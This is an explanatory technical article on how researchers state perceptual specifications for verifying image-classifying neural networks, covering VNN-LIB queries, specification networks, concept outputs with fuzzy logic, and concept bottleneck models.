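# Stating perceptual specifications through concept bottlenecks and vision-language embeddings

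## Why can "stop sign" not be written as a formula over pixels?

Formal verification uses software to prove that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers have long relied on it, and over roughly the past ten years researchers have extended it to neural networks, including some that help steer cars. For a network that works on images, the natural requirements are about things in the world. For example, a car must brake when a stop sign comes into view, and a driver-assistance system must not overlook a pedestrian. Such a requirement is called a perceptual specification, and nobody knows how to write one directly in terms of pixel values. Researchers have therefore tried to get definitions of things like stop signs from learned components. Some use concept bottleneck models, which first predict named properties such as "red" or "has wheels" and then compute their output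 from those predictions. Others use vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text.

### Specifications, counterexamples and solvers

A specification states precisely what a network must do, in a form that a program can check. It has an input scope, the set of inputs for which it should hold. Verification means either proving that the specification holds for every input in the scope or finding a counterexample, an input for which it fails. Testing checks only the inputs that someone tries.

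The standard example is local robustness. Let f be a classifier, x one fixed image and ε a small number. The classifier is locally robust at x if the following holds:

for every image x′: if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then f(x′) = f(x).

The condition after "if" defines the input scope, a box around x containing every image whose pixel values all lie within ε of the original ones. The part after "then" requires the label to stay the same. A counterexample, better known as an adversarial example, is an image in the box that gets a different label. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so even a very small box holds far more images than anyone could test.

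A verifier covers every input in the scope by searching for a counterexample. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) describe the usual procedure in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. The verifier writes the network as a set of constraints, adds the input scope and the negation of the requirement, and uses a solver to search for values that satisfy all the constraints. If the solver finds such values, they contain a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, the specification holds throughout the scope. Most neurons compute a weighted sum s and apply ReLU(s), which returns s if s is positive and 0 otherwise, so the solver has two cases to consider for each of these neurons.

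The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) include a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two numbers a and b and computes ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). Suppose the specification is that the output never falls below a. The last two terms add up to b, so the output is ReLU(a − b) + b. If a ≥ b, the output equals a. If a < b, it equals b, which is above a. The specification therefore holds for every pair of real numbers.

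With n such neurons there can be 2ⁿ combinations of cases, too many to check in all but small networks. Practical tools first compute bounds on each neuron's values inside the scope, and split into cases only where the bounds do not settle which case applies. The tool α,β-CROWN works this way and won the 2026 round of the field's annual competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool can run out of time and return neither a proof nor a counterexample.

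### What the standard query format can express

The field has settled on a common language for verification queries, called VNN-LIB. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the current version in December 2025, and every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition used it. A query declares one or more networks and then lists assertions about their inputs and outputs. The assertions describe a counterexample, so the answer "unsatisfiable" means that the specification holds. A local robustness query has two inequalities for each pixel value, which together define the box, and one "or" statement that some other class scores at least as high as the original one.

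*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the grammar. Version 1.0 allowed constraints only on the input and output of a single network. A query can now involve several networks and constrain the values in a hidden layer. This helps with perceptual specifications, because a query can place a separate detector beside the network under verification or refer to a vector inside it. Query writers can also declare number types. Many solvers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but the deployed software rounds at every step and may behave differently very close to a boundary. Query writers who choose the new "real" type explicitly accept that risk.

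The assertion language is still small. It has "and", "or", comparisons, addition, subtraction and multiplication. It has no quantifiers, so an assertion cannot contain its own "for every" or "there is". A query can only test whether some input satisfies all the assertions together. Assertions refer to every number by position, so X[0,2] is the entry in row 0, column 2 of the input.

A formula over input positions works for tabular data because each position has a fixed meaning. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a credit model whose third input is the applicant's age, so "applicants younger than 50" is a single inequality. Fairness can be stated just as briefly, by requiring the same decision for any two applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex. In a photograph, the third number is the brightness of one spot in one colour,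 and it isn't tied to any particular object. The paper contrasts the credit model with the requirement that a classifier should still recognise a bird when something covers its beak. The beak falls on different pixels in different photographs, so no fixed list of positions can stand for it.

### The argument that perceptual concepts resist definition

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry raised this difficulty in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), using the example of a module in an autonomous vehicle that distinguishes humans from other objects. They argued that specifications for learned components are hard to write, and impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Seshia, Desai and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about any perceptual task that mimics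 human perception. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for verifying perception systems with the help of simulators, states that no exact characterisation of a pedestrian exists, and that a handmade model would be tedious to build and still incomplete.

Xie and colleagues add a reason to expect that this will not change. A pixel formula for "stop sign" would have to capture the essential features of all possible stop signs, in every position, shape and orientation. A programmer who had such a formula could detect stop signs by running it on each image, and nobody would need to train a detector. Engineers use learning for exactly those tasks for which they lack a formula. Bollig makes the same point about telling dogs from cats.

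A formula that decides whether pixels show a stop sign is already a stop-sign detector, so writing the specification is as hard as writing the program. Elsewhere in computing, the specification is often much easier to write. For example, one line of logic can state that a list is in order without giving any hint of how to sort it. A formula doubles as a detector when a computer can simply evaluate it, as with the quantifier-free formulas in VNN-LIB. This is less clearly true of a definition like "some scene with a stop sign in it would produce this image", which nobody can apply without searching through scenes. *CAMUS* uses roughly this kind of definition by including the simulator itself in the verification problem, so any proof covers only images the simulator can produce.

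A trained stop-sign detector is itself a formula over pixels, with a very large number of weights, so the argument does not rule out a pixel formula. But we lack one that a person could read and recognise as a correct definition.

One response is to specify the behavior of the whole vehicle and leave the network's task undefined. Seshia and colleagues recommended this in 2016, and the later survey formalizes the requirement that a moving vehicle always stay more than a safe minimum distance Δ from objects in the environment. This requirement can be written without defining a pedestrian. But verifying it takes a model of the vehicle, the road and the camera, and someone still has to work out what the network must do for the vehicle to meet it. The survey acknowledges that the constraints previously derived this way help engineers decide where to search for counterexamples, but are not a specification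 for the network.

### Why robustness around known images is no substitute

Proving local robustness around each photograph in a collection of stop signs does not replace a definition, because the proofs can miss nearly identical pictures. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03, so each proof covers only images in which every pixel value is within 0.03 of the original. If the camera moves slightly and the sign lands two pixels further to the left, pixels along its left edge that used to show pale sky now show red, and their green value drops from perhaps 0.8 to 0.1. A single change of that size means the proof does not cover the new photograph, although any driver would call it the same picture.

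Enlarging the box by increasing ε does not help. At ε = 0.5, the box around any photograph contains the grey image in which every value is 0.5. The box around the stop sign photograph therefore overlaps the box around a photograph of an empty road, and no classifier that tells the two photographs apart can be robust at both. Using more photographs adds more small boxes, but nearly all real stop signs still fall outside them.

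The requirement itself has a second gap, because local robustness only compares the network's answers with each other. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a verifier may well prove that it does so throughout the box. Whoever writes the query can supply the correct label, but only for images that a person has already labelled. Global robustness, which requires similar outputs for every pair of similar inputs, does not depend on known images, but it makes this gap worse because a network that gives every image the same label satisfies it. Seshia, Desai and colleagues likewise conclude that robustness is not enough by itself, and call for similarity to be defined by what a scene contains (cars, pedestrians, the road) rather than by its pixels.

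### Encoders, embeddings and CLIP

Trained networks contain descriptions that are closer to the contents of a scene than pixels are, but people cannot read them directly. We can divide a classifier into two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder turns an image into an embedding, a vector of typically several hundred numbers. The head, often a single layer, turns the embedding into a prediction.

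Suppose an encoder produces embeddings of only two numbers, and maps a photograph of a fire engine to (3, 4) and one of a tomato to (4, −3). A head might score "truck" as the first number plus twice the second, and "tomato" as twice the first number minus the second. The fire engine gets 11 for truck and 2 for tomato, and the tomato gets −2 for truck and 11 for tomato.

A concept direction is a vector in the same space towards which embeddings tend to point when a concept is present. Let (1, 0) be the direction for "red" and (0, 1) the direction for "has wheels". Cosine similarity measures how well an embedding z lines up with a direction c:

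cos(z, c) = (z · c) / (|z| |c|)

Here z · c is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |z| is the length of z. The similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and is 0 for perpendicular ones. The fire engine's embedding has length 5, so its similarity is 3/5 = 0.6 with "red" and 4/5 = 0.8 with "has wheels". The tomato's similarities are 0.8 with "red" and −0.6 with "has wheels". Doubling every number in an embedding doesn't change its similarities.

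VNN-LIB has no division or square roots, but comparing two concepts doesn't require them. The length of z appears on both sides and cancels, so in the example "has wheels more strongly than red" becomes the inequality z₂ > z₁.

CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, obtains the directions in its embedding space from text. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained it on about 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their captions and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. It then adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs score higher and the N² − N mismatched pairs score lower. In effect, the encoders are trained to match each image to its caption, and each caption to its image, from among those in the batch.

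After training, the text embedding of "a photo of a stop sign" tends to lie nearer to the embeddings of stop sign photographs than to those of other photographs, and it can serve as a concept direction without further labelling. Nobody defines a stop sign at any point in the procedure. The model is trained on whether a picture and a piece of text appeared together.

### Where a definition might come from

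The proposals for filling the gap all use a learned function in place of the missing definition, but they get it from different sources. Xie and colleagues train a second network, which they call a specification network, to detect stop signs and use its output in the specification. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) attaches a small learned classifier near the output layers of the network being verified, an Audi network that computes where a car should go next. In a concept bottleneck model, the network's own intermediate predictions provide the vocabulary for the specification. In a CLIP-like model, the text encoder can provide it, and the specification language Con_spec uses this approach. Elboher and colleagues keep the ordinary pixel query and use a detector to find the beak in one photograph at a time.

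## Can a trained classifier stand in for the missing definition?

When a trained classifier replaces a definition, the specification uses the classifier's prediction wherever a person would write "the image shows a stop sign". The classifier can be a separate network or read a layer of the network under verification, either near the output or earlier. This choice affects how many neurons a verifier has to encode and which concepts the classifier can detect.

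### A detector inside the specification

Xie and colleagues designed a language for such specifications, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NESAL). A NESAL property consists of a pre-condition that restricts the inputs, a list of network calls that store each network's output in a variable, and a post-condition that must hold afterwards. The layout comes from Hoare logic, a 1969 notation for stating what a piece of code must do.

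Let f be the network under verification, which turns a camera image into one of the commands "left", "right", "accelerate" and "decelerate". Let g be a specification network that answers "yes" if it detects a stop sign and "no" otherwise. The requirement that the car slow down for stop signs becomes:

{x₁ = x₂}
y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)
{y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

The first line gives both networks the same image, and the last requires f to slow the car whenever g outputs "yes". Nothing else restricts the image, so the property covers every possible array of pixel values.

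Most such arrays look like static on a television screen, and few engineers care how a car would react to them. Xie and colleagues therefore add an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. One of theirs has 196 inputs, ten hidden neurons and 196 outputs, so it has to squeeze each image through ten numbers. It copies images like those in its training data fairly well and other images badly. If a is the autoencoder, d a distance between images and P the original requirement, the restricted property is:

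{true}
y₁ ← f(x) ∧ y₂ ← a(x)
{d(x, y₂) ≤ ε → P(x, y₁)}

If the autoencoder reconstructs an image poorly, the image satisfies this property automatically. A learned model now defines the input scope too, and whoever picks ε decides how familiar an image must look before the requirement applies.

To check a property, Xie and colleagues follow the usual procedure, but with all the networks in one set of constraints. Those for f form a formula φ_f, which is true exactly when its variables hold the values that f would compute, and those for g form a formula φ_g. The solver looks for a solution of

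pre-condition ∧ φ_f ∧ φ_g ∧ ¬post-condition.

In the example, a solution is an image for which g outputs "yes" and f outputs a command other than "decelerate". Theorem 1 in the extended version of the paper mistakenly states that f satisfies the property if and only if this formula is satisfiable. The last word should be "unsatisfiable".

This formula does not distinguish the tested network's neurons from the specification's, so existing solvers can handle it. Xie and colleagues used Marabou, a solver for ReLU networks. The standard version accepted only one network per query, so they extended its input language and added bookkeeping to record which variable belongs to which network. They left the core of the solver largely unchanged. Roy and colleagues explain that users of VNN-LIB 1.0 worked around the same restriction by merging several networks into one file, so the file they verified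 differed from the ones they deployed. Version 2.0 makes this merging unnecessary.

The extra networks in a specification can be built by hand instead of trained, as Boetius and Leue (2023) do in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*. One of their examples is monotonicity, here the requirement that a certain output must not rise when a certain input rises. A small network takes any two inputs and uses a minimum and a maximum to put the relevant entries in ascending order. Another subtracts the second output from the first, and the result must never be negative. Ordinary neurons can compute all of this exactly, since the maximum of a and b equals ReLU(a − b) + b. Boetius and Leue had not yet run experiments, but they prove that checking the combined network is equivalent to checking the original requirement.

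They can prove this because monotonicity already has a formula, which their networks express in another form. A stop-sign detector only approximates its concept, but the solver still treats every "yes" from the detector as correct.

### Fifty proofs that may be empty

Xie and colleagues tried their verifier on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has about 52,000 photographs of 43 kinds of sign. They used only the first ten kinds. They wrote three properties:

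- P1: if the specification network detects class c, the network under verification outputs c.
- P2: if the autoencoder copies the image well and the network under verification outputs c, its confidence in c exceeds δ.
- P3: two networks with different architectures give outputs that differ by at most ε on every input.

The networks were tiny. For P1 on traffic signs, the network under verification had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, and the detector had three hidden layers of five each. The team shrank the photographs to 16 by 16 pixels to keep verification tractable. The networks had 256 inputs, one per pixel, so they received no colour. The digit images stayed at 28 by 28 pixels, except for P2, where the team reduced them to 14 by 14.

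Each dataset had ten tasks for P1, 200 for P2 and ten for P3. Xie and colleagues repeated everything five times with newly trained networks, for a total of 2,200 tasks. On the digits, the verifier ran out of time on one P1 task and found counterexamples in all the others. On the traffic signs, it refuted P2 and P3 every time and proved P1 every time. Those 50 P1 tasks were the only ones it proved. Xie and colleagues attribute the many counterexamples to not having trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties.

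The 50 proofs may not show anything about traffic signs. A specification of the form "if A then B" also holds when A is never true, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. In the conference version of the paper, Xie and colleagues write that they believe this happened here because the specification network did not detect its intended class at such a low resolution. In the extended version, they mention the resolution but not the vacuity.

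Their suspicion is reasonable, because P1 covers every array of 256 numbers, including noise. For the property to hold in any other way, the network under verification would have to output c for every noise pattern that triggers the detector. Two separately trained networks are unlikely to agree that well, and they did not in any digit task that finished.

A second query could test whether the proof is vacuous by leaving out f and checking whether any input makes g output "yes". If the solver determines that none exists, the proof is vacuous. If it finds one, the input may still be noise, so one would also want to run g on labelled photographs of the sign. The detector's overall accuracy is a poor guide, because a detector for one sign among 43 can output "no" for every photograph and still classify most of them correctly.

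The counterexamples were more useful than the proofs, because an engineer can learn something from a badly classified digit even if no proof of P2 ever succeeds. Xie and colleagues also checked a version of P2 on the digits without the autoencoder, using the unmodified Marabou. Those counterexamples were often random noise, and the team could not find one that resembled the dataset. The two counterexamples they show with the autoencoder in the specification look much more like digits.

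### Why not deploy the detector?

The approach seems circular. If g recognises stop signs well enough to define them, the car could use g instead of f.

Xie and colleagues address this worry indirectly when they advise where specification networks should come from. They recommend that developers train g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture and training settings, to avoid systematic errors. They also suggest that researchers and companies could share specification networks in public repositories, and that regulators or testing organisations such as Germany's TÜV could issue reference networks that future systems have to match.

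If g is trained on different data and has a different architecture, as advised, it can be a useful check on f without being better than f. Any disagreement reveals a mistake by one of them, although both may still make the same mistake. The proposal for official networks relies on authority instead. Manufacturers' networks would have to agree with a reference network, much as scales must agree with a reference weight, even if someone could build a better one. In the driving example, g also could not replace f because it only detects stop signs, and the car needs a network that steers.

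But these answers do not address another version of the objection. The manufacturer could keep f and add a rule that the car brakes whenever g outputs "yes". The stop-sign property would then hold by construction, without a solver. With a proof, the car does not have to run g, and the developers learn something about f itself. But an f that provably slows down whenever g outputs "yes" still slows down for every red balloon that g misclassifies as a stop sign, and the property does not constrain f when g misses a real sign.

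This suggests a better reason not to deploy the specification network, which is that it should avoid a different kind of error from a deployed detector. A detector in a car should hardly ever miss a sign, even if that means some false alarms. A specification network can miss some signs but should hardly ever raise a false alarm, because f has to comply with it every time. If it misses too many signs, though, the proofs become vacuous again.

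Verification currently makes it hard to use a specification network far larger and slower than anything that fits in a car, because the solver has to encode the neurons of g along with those of f. In the traffic sign experiments, the detector had 15 hidden neurons and the network it was meant to check had 36.

### A classifier near the output

A classifier that reuses the layers of the network under verification can take much less computation to check. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng and colleagues consider the requirement that a driving network must never suggest steering strongly left when the road bends strongly right. The steering condition is easy to write as inequalities over the output. For the bend in the road, they train an "input property characterizer", a small classifier h that takes the neuron values of a layer near the output as its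 input.

Let v be the vector of values in that layer, and let t be the remaining layers, which turn v into the output. The solver looks for a vector v such that

h(v) = 1 and t(v) steers strongly to the left.

Every image produces some v, so if no such vector exists, no image that h classifies as a right bend can lead to strong left steering. The solver doesn't need to analyze the earlier layers, which helps because networks of this kind can have millions of neurons.

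However, the search also includes vectors that no image would ever produce, and any one of them can make the proof fail. Bounds on v computed from the range of possible pixel values can exclude some of these vectors. But when Cheng and colleagues started from all possible images, verification always produced counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without any texture. They therefore used an assume-guarantee argument, recording the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training images and carrying out the proof only within those ranges. If a neuron's training values run from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof assumes that its values always stay in that range, and a monitor in the car raises a warning when one falls outside. Ranges for single neurons were often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons.

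The argument still depends on h being right. Cheng and colleagues first assume that h classifies all its training images correctly and generalises perfectly to all others, then relax this assumption. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right bend and h misses it. The proof does not cover such images, so the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaves safely on the training images. If one image in ten shows a right bend and h misses one in twenty of these bends, γ is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and the guarantee holds with probability 99.5%.

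This figure makes specifications about rare events look better than they are, because γ is a share of all images. If a condition occurs in one image in a hundred and h always answers "no", then γ is 0.01 and the guarantee has a probability of 99%, even though the proof covers no image in which the condition occurs. The share of bends that h misses, one in twenty in the example above, would be a more informative number to report alongside this figure.

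Cheng and colleagues applied the method to Audi's network for choosing where a car should go next, using data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway. Subject to the monitor, they proved that the network would not suggest steering to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove the more interesting requirement, that it would never suggest steering straight ahead in a right bend. They suspect the main reason is a limitation of the network itself.

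For some conditions, Cheng and colleagues could not train a usable classifier. When h had to detect vehicles in the adjacent lanes, it did barely better than chance. They point to information bottleneck theory, which holds that a network that reduces a large image to a few numbers discards whatever its output does not need. If the layer contains no information about the adjacent lanes, the suggested driving point cannot depend on them. An engineer would want to know this, but the specification still could not refer to adjacent traffic. Moving h to an earlier layer might recover the information, but the solver would then have to encode more layers.

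### Concept outputs and fuzzy rules

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, train classifiers on the hidden layers of Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, two networks that draw boxes around objects in photographs. They train a linear model for each of five body parts (eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle) without changing the network. Each model uses the one layer where its body part is easiest to find. In Mask R-CNN, that layer was one earlier for eyes than for arms. The model computes a weighted sum at each position in the layer and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which gives a rough map of where the body part appears.

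With these concept outputs they can state the rule "heads and limbs belong to a person" for every pixel p:

IsBodyPart(p) → IsPartOfAPerson(p)

The attached models detect body parts, and the network's boxes show where it has detected people. A pixel that breaks the rule may belong to a pedestrian the network missed, even though one of its layers registered an arm.

The classifier's outputs are numbers such as 0.8, but ordinary logic only works with true and false. One can round each output to true or false at 0.5, or use a fuzzy logic, which calculates with degrees of truth. Fuzzy logics differ in their formulas for "and" and "or", but Schwalbe and colleagues always compute "not A" as 1 minus the degree of truth of A, and read "if A then B" as "not A or B".

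Take the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign", and suppose that a network gives 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.3 for stop sign. The three standard logics give these results:

| Logic | a and b | red and octagonal | not a or b | Score of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 0.8 | max(1 − a, b) | 0.3 |
| Product | a · b | 0.72 | 1 − a + a · b | 0.496 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.7 | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.6 |

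If a score of at least 0.5 counts as passing, the image breaks the rule under Gödel and product logic but satisfies it under Łukasiewicz logic. Rounding the outputs first also gives a violation, since "red" and "octagonal" become true and "stop sign" becomes false. The network and the image are the same in every case, so whoever writes the specification has to choose a logic and a threshold along with the rule. The meaning of "stop sign" doesn't determine either choice.

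The experiments show the same sensitivity. Schwalbe and colleagues used the body-part rule to flag photographs in which a detector had missed a person. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty images that the alarms catch. With the alarm threshold at 0.5, the F1 score for Mask R-CNN was 0.15 with rounding, 0.24 with product logic and 0.28 with Łukasiewicz logic. With the best threshold for each, all three scored about 0.46. The advantage of fuzzy logic therefore depended largely on where the threshold was set, but it still helps someone who has no data for tuning the threshold.

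The definition of "if … then" also matters. Another standard definition, the residuated implication, equals min(1, b/a) in product logic. For a patch of sky with a body-part value of 0.02 and a person value of 0.01, "not A or B" gives 0.98 and the residuated implication gives 0.5. Schwalbe and colleagues found that the residuated implication caused many false alarms where both values were small, and settled on "not A or B".

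That choice brings back a milder form of vacuous satisfaction. Most pixels in a photograph show no body part, so they satisfy the rule almost perfectly and raise the average. Under Gödel logic, the average scores over all test images were 0.994 for Mask R-CNN and 0.988 for EfficientDet. The order is plausible, since Mask R-CNN is the better detector, but neither score is much evidence of how the networks treat arms and legs. When the team searched for the most illogical images, they left out pixels with almost no violation of the rule.

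The concept outputs were weak. Schwalbe and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each body part and divided it by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. At the best threshold, Mask R-CNN scored 0.44 for eyes and 0.18 for wrists, and EfficientDet scored 0.34 for eyes and 0.14 for ankles. The true areas were approximations derived from marked points on the body. For the person class, which the networks had been trained to detect, the scores were 0.81 and 0.68.

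Even so, the rule picked up some real errors. Given one image where the detector missed a substantial person area and one where it did not, the rule ranked the first as more suspicious about 63% of the time for Mask R-CNN and 70% for EfficientDet, compared with 50% for guessing. For EfficientDet, the threshold could be set so that at least 95% of the alarms were correct, but the alarms then caught only about a tenth of the images with substantial misses. In the lowest-scoring images, the team noticed that EfficientDet overlooked people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse human features with those of animals and puppets.

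The method scores one image at a time, so it does not prove anything over a set of inputs, despite the word "verification" in the title. Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that it shares the limits of all testing, including its dependence on representative test data.

### Attacks that break a rule

Searching for counterexamples near a given photograph falls between scoring photographs and proving a property. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose searching for small changes to an image that make a network break a rule about concepts, such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". An ordinary adversarial attack on a stop sign photograph tries to remove the label "stop sign" by any means. It may succeed by suppressing the network's internal response to red, which doesn't break the rule because the network no longer detects red. An attack on the rule must remove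 the label while keeping both concept outputs high.

A rule can also exclude a label when a concept is absent, as in "not octagonal implies not stop sign." An attack on this rule searches for an image that is still labeled a stop sign even though the network's octagon output has dropped. Ordinary attacks would never report this image, because the label is still correct.

The attacker takes an existing attack method and replaces the network's output with the fuzzy truth value of the rule. The method then uses the gradient to find the small pixel changes that lower this value fastest. The choice of logic affects which changes those are. With the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 from the table, the Gödel score depends only on the stop sign value, so the attack starts by lowering that value. The product score also falls when red or octagonal rises, so the attack lowers the stop sign value and raises the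 other two at the same time.

Dankworth and Schwalbe prove two theorems about these attacks. Here α is the combination of concepts, such as "red and octagonal", and l is the label.

- Theorem 1: ordinary attacks are a special case. If α is always true, breaking the rule "α implies l" means removing the label l, and breaking "α implies not l" means producing it.
- Theorem 2: the network outputs that count as a successful attack on "α implies l" form a subset of those that count as a successful attack on l alone. The same holds for "not l".

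The second theorem follows because counterexamples to "α implies l" must satisfy α and lack l, so they are a subset of everything that lacks l. Dankworth and Schwalbe describe this as a smaller search space. The theorem limits which outputs count as a success, but it does not show that an attacker will find one faster. The two sets may be equal, and if there are fewer counterexamples, they can be harder to find. Dankworth and Schwalbe also hypothesize that retraining a network on such counterexamples would be especially efficient. Their experiments, on MNIST, GTSRB and the large photograph collection ImageNet, were still planned when the paper appeared.

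After a successful attack, it is also unclear whether the network or the concept output failed. The attack may have turned the sign grey while the "red" output stayed high, in which case the network was right to drop the label and the concept output was wrong. A disagreement between f and a specification network is ambiguous in the same way, and in both cases somebody has to look at the image to decide which one is wrong.

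Linear concept outputs would also suit a formal verifier. Such an output exceeds 0.5 exactly when a weighted sum of the values in its layer is positive, so "red" corresponds to a single linear inequality. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query could specify an image for which the sums for "red" and "octagonal" are both positive but some other class scores at least as high as "stop sign". There would be no need to choose between fuzzy logics, because each output is either above or below its threshold. In an appendix, Dankworth and Schwalbe sketch how these inequalities could narrow a verifier's search layer by layer.

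Dankworth and Schwalbe prefer attached outputs to separate specification networks, which need more training, and to definitions taken from CLIP, which they consider imprecise for visually similar terms. However, the network's prediction does not pass through the attached outputs, so retraining the network to resist the attacks can change its layers and leave the "red" output measuring something else. They suggest freezing the layers below the concept outputs, or retraining the outputs along with the network, which would require concept labels again.

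## How does a concept bottleneck give a specification its vocabulary?

A concept bottleneck model computes its label only from its concept outputs, whereas a finished network with concept outputs attached can compute its label without them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave bottleneck models their name and usual form. Here g, no longer a separate detector, is the first part of the network and turns an image x into a list of numbers, one for each named concept. The second part, h, computes the label from that list alone, so the prediction is h(g(x)). A rule like "red and octagonal implies stop sign" then concerns only h, and a verifier can check it without encoding any pixels.

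### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues build a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one neuron per concept, then training those neurons on concept labels supplied by people. They tried this on knee x-rays, using ten clinical features such as bone spurs as the concepts. They also tried it on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. They gave every bird the attributes shared by most birds of its species in the data, so if most crows had black wings, every crow was labelled as black-winged.

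They compared three training schemes:

- Independent: g learns to predict the concepts, and h learns to predict the label from the true concepts. In use, h receives g's predictions instead.
- Sequential: g learns first, and h then learns from g's predictions, including the wrong ones.
- Joint: both learn at once, minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. With a small λ, the concept values can drift towards whatever helps the label.

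On the birds, the error rates were:

| Model | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

For the ordinary network, the last column gives the error of linear classifiers attached after training. Building the concepts into the network cut the concept error by about two thirds but made species predictions somewhat less accurate. On the x-rays, it did not reduce accuracy. Even an error of 3.4% over 112 attributes means almost four wrong attributes per photograph on average.

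The form in which h receives the concepts greatly affects verification. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) distinguishes soft concepts, which are numbers between 0 and 1, from hard concepts, which are those numbers rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. Rounding removes extra information about the label that a soft value might carry (leakage), but lowers accuracy. In the sequential and joint bird models, h receives logits, which are raw scores that can be any real number and from which the network computes the soft values.

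Because the label depends only on the concept list, a person can also correct the label by changing a concept's value. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite that value, and h recomputes the grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten x-ray concepts with their true values, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse, because the model's predicted values no longer matched the concepts well.

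Those corrections were simulated. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested the idea with 705 people who sorted emails or identified sparrows. Corrections helped only if people found the task difficult, could recognise the concepts easily and used the option to correct them. In the email task, people who could correct the concepts reached 83% accuracy and people who saw only the model's label reached 81%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

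### Checking a rule about h

Suppose h computes the stop-sign score

s = 2 · red + 2 · octagon + 1 · text − 3.5

and answers "stop sign" if s is positive. With hard concepts there are eight possible inputs, and the rule "red and octagon implies stop sign" concerns two of them. Without text the score is 0.5, and with text it is 1.5. Both are positive, so the rule holds. The converse holds too, since the best score without red or without octagon is −0.5.

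With soft concepts, "red" has to mean something like "red is at least 0.5", and the rule fails. At red 0.6, octagon 0.6 and text 0, red and octagon both pass the threshold, but the score is 1.2 + 1.2 − 3.5 = −1.1. A linear program, which finds the lowest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, gives the worst case as −1.5, at red 0.5, octagon 0.5 and text 0. The converse also fails. At red 0.3, octagon 1 and text 1, the score is 0.1, so the model predicts "stop sign" although red is below its threshold.

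Raising the threshold repairs the original rule. If red and octagon are both at least θ, the lowest possible score is 4θ − 3.5, which is positive when θ is above 0.875. The rule "red and octagon both at least 0.9 implies stop sign" therefore holds for every soft input. However, it applies to fewer images, and if g rarely outputs values that high, it holds almost vacuously.

With logits, no threshold on red and octagon is enough, because the text logit has no lower limit. A very negative value, such as −1,000, can outweigh red and octagon logits that meet their thresholds. The verifier therefore needs a lower limit for text. It could take one from the training data and monitor whether the logit stays above it, as Cheng and colleagues did for the Audi network.

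Larger vocabularies rule out enumeration, since 112 hard concepts have more than 10³³ combinations. If h is linear, the verifier can find the worst case directly by setting each concept that the rule leaves open to whichever end of its range lowers the score. With 200 species, it repeats this for the score difference between the required species and each of the other 199. It needs a linear program only if further constraints link the concepts, such as a requirement that the values for different wing colours add up to at most 1. Koh and colleagues used a linear h for the birds and a three-layer h for the x-rays. The three-layer h requires a neural network solver, but the solver starts from ten inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

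*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for the smallest sets of concepts that guarantee a prediction. With some heads, adding a concept can never change the prediction, so one run of the head shows whether a set is sufficient. The stop-sign example has only positive weights, so with hard concepts it is enough to switch on red and octagon, leave text off and check that the score is 0.5.

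### Heads made of logical rules

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) replaces h with a small set of logical rules that the model learns in training. Each rule marks every concept as required, forbidden or irrelevant. A neural network, the selector, picks one rule for each image, and the answer is "yes" if the predicted concepts satisfy that rule.

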